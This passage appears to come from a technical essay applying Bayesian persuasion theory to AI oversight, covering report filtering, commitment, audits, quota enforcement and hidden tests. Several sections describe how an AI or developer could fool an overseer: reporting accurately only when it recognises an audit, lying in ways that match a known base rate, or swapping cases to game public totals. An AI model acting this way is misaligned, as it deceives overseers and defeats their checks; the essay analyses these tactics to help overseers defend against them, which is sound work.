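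If all scores are equally likely and the threshold distribution is the same as before, the cutoff is about 0.23 and the average score above it is about 0.61. The intermediary reports the exact scores of the worst 23% of systems and calls the rest "good". The overseer approves 55% of systems on average, compared with 50% under either full disclosure or silence.

*The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019) gives a method for checking that no other rule does better. It treats beliefs as goods that the designer buys at certain prices, and uses the prices to verify a proposed rule. Here the price curve follows $G$ up to the cutoff and the tangent line after it. This curve is convex, so a party whose payoffs followed it would choose full disclosure and earn the same 55%. Since the curve is never below $G$, no rule can give the intermediary more than 55%.

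Kolotilin and colleagues apply the result to a government that decides which media outlets to censor. Each outlet approves of the government if the government's quality exceeds the outlet's standard. Under conditions like those above, the government permits outlets with low standards and censors the rest. It censors more outlets when citizens already favour it. By the same logic, a developer that chose which pass-or-fail safety tests to publish would publish the easy ones and withhold the hard ones.

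The cutoff rule is fairly robust to the overseer's errors. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) proves that censorship remains optimal when the overseer makes random mistakes, if the intermediary's payoff doesn't depend on the state. The intermediary can treat such an overseer much like one with an uncertain threshold, because the overseer's chance of approving rises smoothly with its belief.

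With a finite list of scores, the best rule may have to randomise at the cutoff. *On Monotone Persuasion* (2024), by Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, shows that if the designer may not randomise and must keep scores in order, upper censorship is still best for an S-shaped payoff, with the cutoff just above or just below the score where the unrestricted rule would randomise. With an M-shaped payoff and continuous scores, the best rule under these restrictions reveals the scores in some intervals and pools the scores in others, but an unrestricted rule may do better by pooling scores that are not adjacent.

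If the intermediary in the running example were banned from randomising, it could only reveal everything or stay silent, so it would reveal everything. Approvals would fall from 60 to 30, and accuracy would rise from 70% to 100%. The ban works only if the intermediary cannot choose the underlying test, since a suitably lenient test would have the same effect as randomising.

Giving the intermediary a share of the overseer's payoff is another way to get more information, but it does not always work. It makes the intermediary's indirect utility more convex. Curello and Sinander (2024), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, show that such a change never leads to a strictly less informative report. With two states, the new report is at least as informative as the old one. With more than two, it may be impossible to rank the reports by informativeness, so some overseers could be worse off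 with the new one.

#### When even the distribution is unknown

An intermediary with no probability distribution for the threshold needs another way to choose a rule. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the intermediary minimises its worst-case regret, the largest possible gap between the approval rate it gets and the rate it could have got if it had known the overseer's preferences. If it knows only how the overseer ranks the states, it can keep this gap to at most $1/e$, about 37 percentage points, however many states there are.

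In the running example, the best such rule puts a random share of all systems, between 37% and 100%, in the approval pile, with smaller shares more likely. The pile contains every safe system and enough unsafe ones to reach the chosen size, and the overseer learns the size. Its belief that a system in the pile is safe can therefore be anything from 0.3 to 0.82. An overseer with a threshold of 0.5 approves piles of up to 60%. On average it approves 23% of all systems, 37 points below what the intermediary could achieve if it knew the threshold, and it is right 76% of the time. The rule uses infinitely many signals although there are only two states and two actions.

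Without the ranking, the intermediary can do much worse. Its minimum regret is 50 points with two states and approaches 100 as the number of states grows. With 400 states, it is at least 90. An intermediary that cannot tell which facts this overseer counts in a system's favour is unlikely to influence the overseer reliably.

Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, prove that in almost all models with finitely many states and actions, a small error about the overseer's preferences changes the intermediary's payoff only slightly. They also give an exception, in which a recruiter is almost indifferent between offering a qualified candidate a short contract and a long one. The candidate can expect a payoff of 0.5 if the recruiter is indifferent and breaks the tie in her favour, but less than 0.1 if the recruiter prefers the short contract even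 slightly.

### Coarser reports that help the overseer

Blackwell's result shows that an overseer who reads everything and reasons correctly never benefits from losing information. A friendly intermediary may still have reason to simplify reports if the overseer has limited attention, makes systematic errors or leaves the decision to someone with different preferences.

#### Limited attention

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning party who informs a reader who must make an effort to process information. The party cares only about the quality of the reader's decision, while the reader also cares about the effort. When there is just one issue, full information is always best. When there are several, withholding information about one can make the reader attend to another. For example, an overseer might spend its time on pages of easy reliability statistics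 and skim the results on dangerous capabilities. Moving the statistics elsewhere could improve its decision, even though they are accurate and relevant.

An intermediary can also help by distorting information, not just by omitting it. The follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), gives a three-state example in which the best report distorts the information when attention costs are moderate.

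An overseer can tell little from a report's length alone about whether it is meant to help. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) finds that a sender who shares the reader's goals uses simple messages to focus attention and prevent mistakes, while one with different goals uses detailed messages to exploit inattention and cause mistakes. Even a friendly sender benefits from commitment, because it will otherwise be tempted to exaggerate. *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) finds that a sender still censors favourable states when the reader must make an effort to learn anything, so bad news is still exact and good news still vague.

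#### Errors in probabilistic reasoning

Suppose an overseer with an approval threshold of 50% gives an honest monitor's grades too little weight. It treats grade A as a 70% chance of safety instead of 90%, and grade B as 45% instead of 60%. It therefore rejects grade B and makes 78 correct decisions per hundred instead of 81. If a single flag replaces the two grades, and the overseer averages its mistaken beliefs according to how often each grade occurs, it estimates a 55% chance of safety and approves both. This brings correct decisions back to 81 per hundred, because the flag groups the grade the overseer would wrongly reject with one it would rightly approve.

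In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) prove a general version of this result. In their model, the overseer has its own evidence as well as an AI system's score, and the designer shares the overseer's goals. If the overseer updates its beliefs correctly, full disclosure is best. If it doesn't, and the designer knows the overseer's own evidence, the best report is a flag, which does strictly better than the full score. If the designer doesn't know that evidence, a good approximation is to set the flag's cutoff where someone relying on the AI score alone would switch from rejecting to approving.

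In an experiment, 150 loan specialists predicted whether applicants would repay on time. One group saw only the applications, and another also saw an AI risk score. Three more groups saw whether the score was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%. In theory, 50% was the best cutoff, and specialists in that group were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They were also about 7% faster than those who saw the full score. The other two cutoffs did less well, so the benefit did not come from simplification alone.

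The trial was a favourable case for flags because the specialists had no useful information beyond what the AI already used. A flag can remove detail that an overseer would need to combine with its own evidence. Dreyfuss and Hoong report, however, that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found coarser AI assessments no better than full disclosure in a fact-checking study with online participants. An overseer should therefore test a flag on its own staff and cases before replacing the score. The best cutoff can also differ between people. Under a model fitted to the loan data, about 45% of the specialists would get a different cutoff, with a predicted gain of 2.5 points.

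#### Delegating to someone with private information

Sometimes an overseer reads a monitor's output and then either decides or hands the case to a specialist who knows more but has different preferences. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows that handing over the case is strictly better than deciding only if the specialist's evidence can lead to two different decisions, each of which the overseer would also have made on that evidence. The specialist's possible beliefs must therefore include one above both parties' thresholds and one below both.

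A better monitor can then make decisions worse, as a numerical example shows. Suppose half of all systems are safe, the overseer's threshold is 0.5 and the specialist's is 0.7. The specialist's own test is right 80% of the time for both safe and unsafe systems. Without a monitor, the specialist's belief that a system is safe is 0.8 after a good result and 0.2 after a bad one. It approves systems with good results and rejects those with bad ones, so 80% of decisions are correct.

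Adding an independent monitor that is right 65% of the time lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 72.5%. After a warning, even a good test result raises the specialist's belief that the system is safe to only 0.68, so the specialist rejects every system with a warning and is right 65% of the time. Without a warning, the specialist follows its own test and is right 80% of the time. The overseer cannot improve on the 72.5% by deciding some cases itself. Slightly vaguer warnings, which left the probability of safety at 0.37 instead of 0.35, would restore 80% accuracy.

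Xu proves that the best monitor in such cases gives as much information as possible about one state and restricts information about the other. Requiring a human to make every decision can also do harm. For example, if the monitor puts the probability of safety at 0.6 and the specialist's evidence can move it only to 0.52 or 0.68, the specialist always rejects and is right 40% of the time, while the overseer would have approved and been right 60% of the time.

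### When a flag is too little

An overseer setting up a reporting chain should ask for more than a flag in any of these cases:

- The overseer takes several decisions. The limit on signals then counts combinations of actions, so two separate yes-or-no decisions may need four signals. Even two decisions about the same probability, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, need three signals from the four-grade monitor: A, B, and C or D. With more than two actions, it can also help to let the overseer choose among report formats. The 2024 version of Dall'Ara's paper cites an example in which such a menu achieves outcomes that no single format can.
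- Several overseers use the same report. A flag set for one threshold can be useless at another, as it was for the overseer who wanted 80% confidence. A shared report can also serve its designer at the group's expense. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, show that when a politician designs a public test of a proposal and a simple majority decides, a majority of voters never gains from the politician's influence and may lose.
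- Whoever sets the flag doesn't know the overseer's threshold. A score lets the overseer apply the threshold itself and change it later. An overseer with private evidence has the same need, because that evidence changes how high a score it requires, and so does one whose prior the designer does not know.
- Someone may audit the decisions later. Merging signals is harmless to the original decision, but it hides from an auditor how strong the evidence was in each case. Aybas and Turkel cite a study by Griffin and Tang of 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The rating agency gave its top grade to 75.5% of the average deal, while its internal model supported only 63.4%. The published grades alone could not have revealed this gap. An overseer can act on a flag as long as the chain also keeps the underlying scores where the intermediary cannot alter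 them.
- The report passes through more than one intermediary. A signal that makes no difference to the overseer's decision can still affect what an intermediary is willing to pass on, as in the earlier chain that needed three signals.

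## Checking whether the reporting rule is binding

Most calculations so far assume that the intermediary keeps to its announced rule. In the running example, an intermediary that is free to break the rule switches all 40 of its "reject" reports to "approve". An overseer who still trusts the announcement then approves all 100 systems, 70 of them unsafe. The overseer is right 30% of the time, compared with 70% without a report.

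An overseer who expects the switch rejects every system, even if the intermediary can send more elaborate messages. The overseer's beliefs must average to 0.3 across messages, so at least one message leaves its belief at 0.3 or below and leads to rejection. If another message gave a better chance of approval, the intermediary would send it for every system, so it would carry no information and the overseer would reject.

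The graph that gives the best rule also gives the value of commitment. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) cites a result by Lipnowski and Ravid for a sender who cares only about the overseer's action. Without commitment, the sender's best payoff is the height of the lowest curve that stays on or above its indirect utility and never rises after falling. The step in the running example already has this shape, so the payoff at 0.3 is zero. The concavification has a height of 0.6 there, so commitment gains the intermediary 60 approvals per hundred systems.

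In the running example, an overseer that knows commitment has failed loses nothing, because it is right 70% of the time either way. In other chains, accuracy depends on commitment. The strict last reviewer with a threshold of 0.8 raised accuracy to 92.5%, but only because the intermediary kept to a rule the reviewer could accept. If the intermediary can relabel rejected systems as approved, the reviewer can't tell which approvals are sound and blocks them all, and accuracy falls back to 70%.

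### Whether fixed weights are a commitment

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides commitment into three parts. The sender decides on a rule in advance, tells the receiver honestly what the rule is, and then follows it. Fixing a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, largely achieves the first and third parts. With the same weights, prompt and sampling settings, the model assigns the same probabilities to its possible outputs whenever it gets the same input. It can't break its rule when it gets a bad result, because its response to bad results is part of the rule.

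An overseer can know that a model's weights are fixed without knowing its reporting rule. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) distinguishes a rule that the receiver can't see from one that nobody fully enforces. A frozen model's rule can be hidden from the overseer even when it is fully enforced. Nobody can yet read a model's complete reporting rule off its weights, so the overseer has to estimate it from examples.

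If an overseer audits 100 approved systems and finds that half are safe, the standard error is five percentage points, so the overseer can't tell whether the true share is 50%, where approval is just acceptable, or 45%, where it is a mistake. An intermediary that wants approvals therefore has to leave a margin. If 60% of its approved systems are safe, a sample of 100 will show a safe majority about 97% of the time. The intermediary then gets about 50 approvals per hundred systems instead of 60, and accuracy rises from 70% to about 80%. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies this conflict between hiding information and making the rule easy to infer, and derives a minimum number of samples that depends on the number of states.

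Sampling also assumes that the audited cases look like the real ones. A model's reporting rule can depend on anything in its input, including clues that someone is auditing it. A model that reports accurately when it recognises an audit and favourably otherwise follows a single fixed rule, but the audit shows only the accurate reports.

Freezing a model's weights doesn't prevent operators who dislike a summary from retraining the model later, changing the prompt, or generating ten summaries and passing on the one they like best. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is impossible or costly, and calls it credible if others believe it will hold. By this definition, a frozen model commits its operator only if changing or bypassing it is costly, and does so credibly only if the overseer has reason to believe this. *Conditional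 Recall* (2025) describes the same weakness in commitments made by showing others one's source code, since they may not be able to inspect all of it and someone may modify it afterwards.

#### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

Changing the reporting rule after learning whether the system is safe does not always alter the outcome. *Informed Information Design* (Koessler and Skreta, 2022) studies a designer who already knows the state when choosing a rule. If the overseer can only approve or reject, a developer that knows its system is safe has no reason to abandon the rule it would have chosen in advance, because that rule already gets every safe system approved.

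When the overseer has a third option, a developer that learns its system is safe can have a reason to abandon the reporting rule. Suppose one system in six is safe. The overseer allows a limited trial if the probability of safety is at least 1/3 and full deployment if it is at least 2/3. The developer gains 2 from a trial and 3 from full deployment. The developer's best rule, if chosen in advance, gets a trial for every safe system and 40% of unsafe ones. It earns the developer 1 on average, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure. But a developer that knows its system is safe gets only 2 and could get 3 by proving safety. Developers with safe systems would rewrite the prompt to reveal the results, and the overseer would become suspicious of the other developers.

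### Whether persuasion is the right model for AI

Some critics consider persuasion the wrong model for AI because people choose the AI's reward. They argue that people who want all the information can penalise the AI heavily for withholding any. For these critics, the hard problem is getting the AI to tell the truth, a problem that persuasion models assume is already solved.

The models depend mainly on the overseer knowing the AI's reporting rule, not on the AI's statements being true. An AI that calls three in seven unsafe systems "safe" is making false statements in ordinary English, but an overseer who knows how often it does so will correctly read "safe" as a 50% chance of safety. Truthfulness problems are largely cases where the overseer doesn't know the rule.

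Choosing the reward also gives less control than the objection suggests. A penalty for withholding information requires someone to find out what the AI withheld. If nobody can, training has to reward something observable, which is often a judge's reaction to the text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human preferences turns a model's text into a persuasion signal, because text scores well when it makes users believe that the model followed their instructions. The reward then depends on the reader's belief, just as an indirect utility does. The developer, whose interests differ from the overseer's, may also be the one choosing the reward.

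This reply supports using an indirect utility to describe what training favours, but it doesn't show that the overseer knows the resulting rule. Without that knowledge, a report is no longer guaranteed to leave the overseer at least as well off as no report would. The reply also doesn't answer two of the critics' points. Someone has to define the possible states in advance, which may be impractical for open-ended questions, and an AI might sway a judge by means other than evidence.

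### Checking the totals

An overseer who can't see how an intermediary arrived at each report may still be able to count how often each message is sent. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) give the examples of universities that publish their grade distributions and credit agencies whose ratings are public. They call a reporting rule credible if the sender can't gain by departing from it while keeping the frequency of each message the same.

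Counting exposes an intermediary that approves everything, because the overseer expects 60 approvals per hundred systems and sees 100. The intermediary can still swap cases, rejecting a safe system that its rule would approve and approving an unsafe one that its rule would reject. Whether it wants to depends on its payoffs:

| Intermediary | Safe, approved | Unsafe, approved | Safe, rejected | Unsafe, rejected | Gain from one swap |
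|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants any approval | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has another use for rejected safe systems | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prefers safe approvals | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The intermediary in the running example gains nothing from a swap, so its usual rule is credible and it still gets 60 approvals. Public totals can therefore replace full commitment when an intermediary seeks approval and cares only about the overseer's action.

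The result changes if the intermediary would rather have unsafe systems approved than safe ones. Lin and Liu give the example of a used-car dealer who gets the same price for any car but would keep a good one if it didn't sell. An AI developer would be in the same position if it could sell a rejected safe system elsewhere but had no other buyer for an unsafe one. It could reject all 30 safe systems and use all 60 approvals on unsafe ones. The totals would still match the promised ones, but only ten decisions in every hundred would be correct.

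No informative rule is credible for this developer. If a message leads to approval, at least half the systems that get it must be safe. Some other message must then lead to rejection, because the overseer's beliefs across messages average to 0.3. The developer gains by swapping safe systems that get the first message with unsafe ones that get the second, so an overseer who understands its motives approves nothing.

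With more states and actions, the developer might gain by moving several cases around in a cycle even if no single swap pays. Lin and Liu prove that a rule is credible exactly when no such cycle pays. For every list of states $\theta_i$ and actions $a_i$ that occur together under the rule,

$$\big[w(\theta_1, a_2) - w(\theta_1, a_1)\big] + \big[w(\theta_2, a_3) - w(\theta_2, a_2)\big] + \dots + \big[w(\theta_n, a_1) - w(\theta_n, a_n)\big] \le 0,$$

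where $w$ is the sender's payoff and each bracket is its gain from giving one state the next action in the list. For a yes-or-no decision, the check costs the sender nothing if both parties value approval more when the system is safe. With more options, this alignment may not be enough. In one of their examples, which has four actions, a sender who would gain from full commitment gains nothing from a credible rule.

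The running example is exactly on the boundary because the intermediary gains equally from safe and unsafe approvals. If it gained even slightly more from unsafe ones, counting would no longer protect the overseer. A fine of just 0.01 for unsafe approvals that come to light later would move the example off the boundary by making every swap a loss for the intermediary. With full commitment, even a fine of 0.9 did not change the intermediary's choice of rule.

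#### Enforcing a quota over time

Jain shows how an overseer can enforce totals when it sees many cases in sequence and the intermediary never learns its decisions. The overseer divides the cases into long blocks and gives each message a quota. In a block of 1,000 systems, it follows up to 600 "approve" messages, then treats any further ones as "reject" until the block ends. If "reject" messages exceed their quota of 400, it treats the surplus as "approve". The intermediary therefore gains nothing by sending extra "approve" messages, and one that cares only about the number of approvals still gets 60% of the systems approved.

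Jain contrasts this with work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who find that repetition can't replace commitment if every decision must be optimal when the overseer makes it. Quotas sometimes require decisions that the overseer would prefer not to make, mostly near the end of a block. Jain's definition of equilibrium allows these small losses, so a real overseer would have to bind itself to the quota.

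The overseer can't detect a sender who swaps cases within the quota if each state is independent of the last. But if states persist over time, the order of the messages gives further evidence. For example, if unsafe systems tend to come in long runs, an overseer should be suspicious of "reject" messages scattered evenly through the block.

### A false report that matches a known rate

An overseer may know how common a problem is but need an AI to report where it occurs. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a risky treatment that would help 40% of patients in *Friend or Foe*. A designer gives an AI an extra attribute that splits the patients into two groups, one with 40% of them and the other with 60%. The designer then asks the AI what share of each group needs treatment, and treats a group if the reported share is at least one half. The designer gains 1 for each treated patient who needs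 the treatment and loses 1 for each who doesn't.

Suppose the patients who need treatment are exactly the smaller group. If the AI reports this, the designer treats only them and earns 0.4 per patient in the population. A misaligned AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known rate, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets a payoff of −0.6.

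Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit the share of cases that the AI can influence. Suppose the attribute separates a small share $q$ of patients from the rest. To get everyone else treated, the AI would have to report a share of at least one half in the larger group. The known rate allows this only if

$$\frac{0.4}{1-q} \ge 0.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q \ge 0.2.$$

If $q$ is below 0.2, the AI can affect only the small group, and the payoff lies between $-q$ and $q$. The designer gives up half of the possible gain, but the worst case improves from −0.6 to about −0.2.

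The right limit depends on how likely the AI is to be misaligned. A designer that weights the best and worst cases by the probabilities that the AI is aligned or misaligned should use the full 40% split when the probability of misalignment is below 1/3, keep the AI's influence just under 20% when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and give the AI no attribute when it is above 1/2.

In the running example, where 30% of systems are safe, an attribute that isolates 30% of them leaves accuracy between 40% and 100%, while one that isolates 10% leaves it between 60% and 80%. If the attribute splits systems into groups of 40% and 60%, the AI can get the larger group approved by reporting that half of it is safe. Accuracy could then fall to 10%, as it did when the developer swapped cases. At this base rate, the gain in the best case always equals the loss in the worst. An overseer who maximises expected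 payoff would therefore trust the AI fully or not at all, unless they considered both cases equally likely. A partial limit makes sense for an overseer who must bound the worst outcome, for instance because they can tolerate unsafe approvals in only 10% of cases.

These ranges are deliberately extreme because the worst case combines an AI whose goal is to do as much damage as possible with an attribute that gives it the most scope for damage. Better background data narrows the range, because the AI's report has to match the known rate in every subgroup. For example, in a subgroup where only 5% of systems are safe, an overseer can get the full benefit of an aligned AI while exposing only 5% of cases to a misaligned one.

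### Several tests and one report

A count of published reports tells an overseer little unless they know how many tests took place. Even a legal duty to publish may not make the count reliable. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a finding that only 40.9% of 4,209 clinical trials met a one-year deadline for submitting results to the US regulator.

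In Dye's model of disclosure, the sender either has evidence or doesn't. In newer models, the sender also designs the tests. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026, first posted in November 2025), the sender runs an unknown number of private tests and can show the overseer any selection of the results. It can't forge a result but has made no other commitment. Arieli and Stewart prove that, in some equilibrium, the sender still gets the full payoff it would get with commitment if (1) it can always run at least one test and (2) the overseer has a possible response that the sender likes no better, in any state, than the actions it would get with commitment.

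Their construction is simple when the sender cares only about the overseer's action. Suppose the intermediary in the running example can run one test or two, with equal probability. It chooses a test that passes every safe system and 32% of unsafe ones, runs it as often as it can, and shows a pass if it gets one. An unsafe system produces a pass 32% of the time with one run and 54% with two. The average is three in seven (43%), the same as under the usual rule, so the intermediary again gets 60 approvals. An overseer who took the pass at face value would put the probability of safety at 57%, rather than the 50% they would reach by allowing for hidden runs.

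The result weakens slightly if the intermediary sometimes can't test at all. The overseer has to reject any system that comes without evidence, including untested ones, because otherwise the intermediary would hide every failure. The usual rule approves every safe system, which is now impossible because some safe systems can't be tested. If no test is possible 5% of the time, approvals fall from 60 to 57. Arieli and Stewart show that, with a small chance of having no test, the sender still gets its full payoff only if its best rule sometimes leads to its least preferred action in every state.

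The payoff can also disappear if the overseer has no response that would deter the sender. In one example, the sender wants the overseer to adopt a product when its quality is low and not to adopt it when its quality is high. By default, the overseer does not adopt it. A sender with a spare test can use it to learn the quality and stay silent when the quality is high, so the overseer can't rely on seeing the promised evidence.

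#### When hidden tests undo the rule

In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the overseer can reject a system after any unexpected report, even one that proves the system safe. Dai and colleagues use a stricter definition of equilibrium, under which the overseer cannot disregard proof. In their model, the sender first runs a public test, then privately runs further tests, up to a limit the overseer doesn't know, and may hide their results.

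A belief is credible if the sender couldn't do better by proving any state that the belief allows. The running example has a yes-or-no decision, and both of its beliefs are credible. At 0.5 the overseer already approves, so proving safety would not help the sender. At 0 the overseer is certain the system is unsafe, so the sender has nothing favourable to prove. For a broad class of payoffs that includes this example, if the beliefs are credible, the sender can still get the commitment payoff in some equilibrium, however uncertain the overseer is about the number of tests.

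The result differs when the overseer chooses between rejection, a trial and full deployment. The developer's best rule leads to a belief of 1/3, which earns it a trial. The developer could then privately test whether the system is safe and publish the result only if it is. This would move a safe system from a trial to full deployment, while an unsafe one would keep its trial. An overseer who expects this becomes more pessimistic whenever no result is published, so the original rule unravels.

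How much the sender loses when it can't commit to a reporting rule depends on what the overseer knows about the number of tests. Dai and colleagues find that if the overseer knows the maximum number, the sender gets its full commitment payoff, meaning what it would get if it could commit, in every equilibrium. It can fill any spare tests with uninformative ones and publish all the results, which proves that it has hidden nothing. If the overseer is almost certain of the maximum, at least one equilibrium still gives the sender close to that payoff. If the overseer is sufficiently uncertain, the sender gets strictly less in every equilibrium. When the number of tests has no upper limit, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything at the start, because the overseer would treat any gap as the worst possible news.

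A register of tests can therefore protect the sender. In Dye's model, the register helped the overseer by showing that evidence existed. Here the developer also designs the tests, so a complete register can make a deliberately vague test more persuasive. An overseer who demands a register should also help decide what the tests measure.

The 60% rule fails if the intermediary already knows the state and can only choose which facts to prove. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that an outcome available with commitment can be achieved in that setting only if it is deterministic. The intermediary's best rule treats identical unsafe systems differently, so its outcome cannot be achieved, and the overseer approves only the 30 safe systems.

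### When a warning has no agreed meaning

An AI and its overseer can need an agreed reporting rule even if they want the same outcome. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but its operator can't see the readings and believes there is a 30% chance that the shelf will collapse. Taking the item is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so the operator's expected value for taking it is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

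The robot can go ahead or, at a cost of 100, ask the operator first. If it asks, she can let it proceed or stop it. If she doesn't treat the question as evidence about the shelf, she relies on the average payoff of 49 and lets the robot proceed. The robot expects this and doesn't ask, even when it knows that the shelf will collapse. She would stop the robot only if she believed the chance of collapse was above 430/1270, or about 0.34.

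The robot is also unsure of the operator's priorities. There is a 50% chance that she would want to stop a hazardous retrieval and a 50% chance that she would want it to go ahead. If both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, asking is worthwhile as long as the chance that she would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 0.12. At 50%, this rule gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per retrieval compared with never asking.

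Tong plots the probability that the operator would want to stop a hazardous retrieval against the operator's initial belief that the shelf is unsafe. The harm that an agreed rule would prevent fills a rectangle on this graph, where the first probability is above 0.12 and the second is at most 0.34. In this region, the robot knows that the action is harmful and that stopping would be worthwhile on average, but the action goes ahead. An agreed rule prevents this harm because the operator's initial belief no longer affects whether the robot should ask.

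An imprecise question can still affect the operator's decision if she knows the rule behind it. If the robot also asked in 80% of cases with a sound shelf, an operator who knew this would put the chance of collapse at about 35% after a question and would stop the robot. She would also stop many safe retrievals, so the rule would be wasteful. If she doesn't know the rule, even a question asked only before real accidents has no effect.

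The operator can gain the missing knowledge from experience. Nine in ten retrievals from the unsafe shelf end in a spill or a toppled stack, and retrievals from a sound shelf never do, so she usually learns the truth after one accident. The robot can also ask before she has learned to respond. If she takes the question into account only from the next round, the robot gives up 100 now for better decisions later. Asking is then better than never asking if the probability that she would want to stop a hazardous retrieval is above 0.12 divided by the weight on the next round's payoff, which is about 0.13 for a weight of 0.9.

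In Tong's model, the robot and the operator receive the same payoff, so the robot has no reason to break the agreed rule. A robot that gained from every completed retrieval would never ask, and the operator could learn nothing about the shelf from its silence.

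## Making up for missing commitment

If nothing binds an intermediary to its reporting rule, an overseer can count its messages or add a strict last reviewer. But counting fails when the intermediary has certain motives, and the reviewer helps only if the intermediary sticks to a rule. Other remedies change what the intermediary earns, what the reporter can offer it, how the overseer decides, or what the reporter knows when it reports. Some of these remedies benefit the intermediary's employer but not the overseer.

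### An employment contract as a filter

A company can bind itself to an employment contract far more easily than to a reporting rule with random elements, which outsiders can hardly verify. *Indirect Persuasion* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2023) shows that such a contract can be enough to make up for the missing commitment to a reporting rule. In the paper's main example, a bank employs an analyst who publishes investment advice. The bank earns commission when clients trade, so it would like to make the advice less precise, but regulations stop it from discussing the advice with the analyst in private. The analyst cares only about keeping the job. The bank announces a set of possible contracts and secretly gives the analyst one of them.

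The same method works in the running example. Suppose a developer employs an evaluator that learns whether each system is safe and keeps the job only if its findings prove correct. The evaluator can publish A, B or C. For each system, the developer secretly picks one of two contracts at random. Under one, A counts as a finding of "safe" and B as "unsafe". Under the other, A counts as "unsafe" and B as "safe". C counts as "unsafe" under both.

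If the system is safe, the evaluator publishes whichever of A and B counts as "safe". If it is unsafe, the evaluator can publish either C or the other of those two letters. Suppose it publishes C for four of every seven unsafe systems and the other letter for the remaining three. The overseer then sees A or B for 60 of every 100 systems, 30 of them safe, and can't tell which are safe. It approves all 60. The developer gets as many approvals as it would with a committed filter, and it still has an exact record of what the evaluator found.

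This depends on the evaluator not caring what the overseer decides. The developer must also have no private channel to the evaluator apart from the contract. Otherwise the developer could ask for A or B on every unsafe system, and the evaluator would lose nothing by agreeing.

Deb and colleagues conclude that rules separating a bank's research from its trading business, which US regulators began to introduce in 2002, may not work, because the bank can still get the same trades as if it saw and filtered the analyst's private information. For the same reason, forbidding an AI developer to edit an evaluator's report may not prevent filtering if the developer writes the evaluator's contract in secret.

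An overseer can demand to see the contract. In the example, it could then decode the letters, and the developer would have to choose between judging its evaluator's findings and getting 60 approvals. Deb and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, clients gain from public contracts if the bank puts little enough weight on commissions. They also construct a case in which public contracts leave an easily persuaded client worse off.

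A developer that trains its own evaluator model does not need a contract, because it can shape the reporting rule directly. The closest it can come to publishing a contract is to publish the reward used to train the evaluator and the criteria for choosing among versions of it. This gives the overseer less than a contract would, since the same reward can produce different reporting rules.

### Paying for a test the overseer cannot see

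Testing whether a system is safe takes work, and an overseer who sees only a recommendation can't tell how much work the evaluator did. *Information Design with Agency* (Perez-Richet, Vigier and Bizzotto, 2019) shows how this affects the test an overseer should ask for. In a version of the paper's example, safe and unsafe systems are equally common, and a correct decision is worth 1 to the overseer. The evaluator's old test is right only about half the time. Switching to a new test costs the evaluator 0.02, and the overseer can base pay only on the recommendation.

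The overseer cannot buy a perfect test. Both the old test and a perfect one recommend approval half the time, so no bonus makes switching worthwhile. The overseer has to ask for a biased test that recommends approval more often. Suppose the new test passes every safe system and some unsafe ones, so that it recommends approval with probability $p$. With a bonus $t$ for each such recommendation and a switching cost $c$, the evaluator switches if

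$$pt - c \ge \tfrac{1}{2}t, \quad\text{that is,}\quad t \ge \frac{2c}{2p-1}.$$

More bias makes the test less accurate but reduces the bonus:

| Unsafe systems passed | Correct decisions | Bonus per approval | Average payment | Overseer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Passing 20% of unsafe systems is best here. The reverse test, which fails every unsafe system and 20% of safe ones and comes with a bonus for rejections, gives the same net gain. It better suits an overseer who is more worried about unsafe approvals.

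There are cheaper options if the overseer can change the terms:

- It can fine the evaluator as well as pay it. With a bonus of 1 for "approve" and a fine of 1 for "reject", a test that passes only 2% of unsafe systems costs the overseer 0.02 on average. But the evaluator then risks fifty times its cost on every recommendation.
- It can require output that only the new test could produce, such as a log in a particular format. The choice of test is then visible, and the problem disappears.
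- It can wait until the truth is known. A bonus of 0.04 for each correct recommendation is enough to buy a perfect test. This is difficult for rejected systems, because nobody may ever learn whether they were safe.

#### Tests that no bonus can buy

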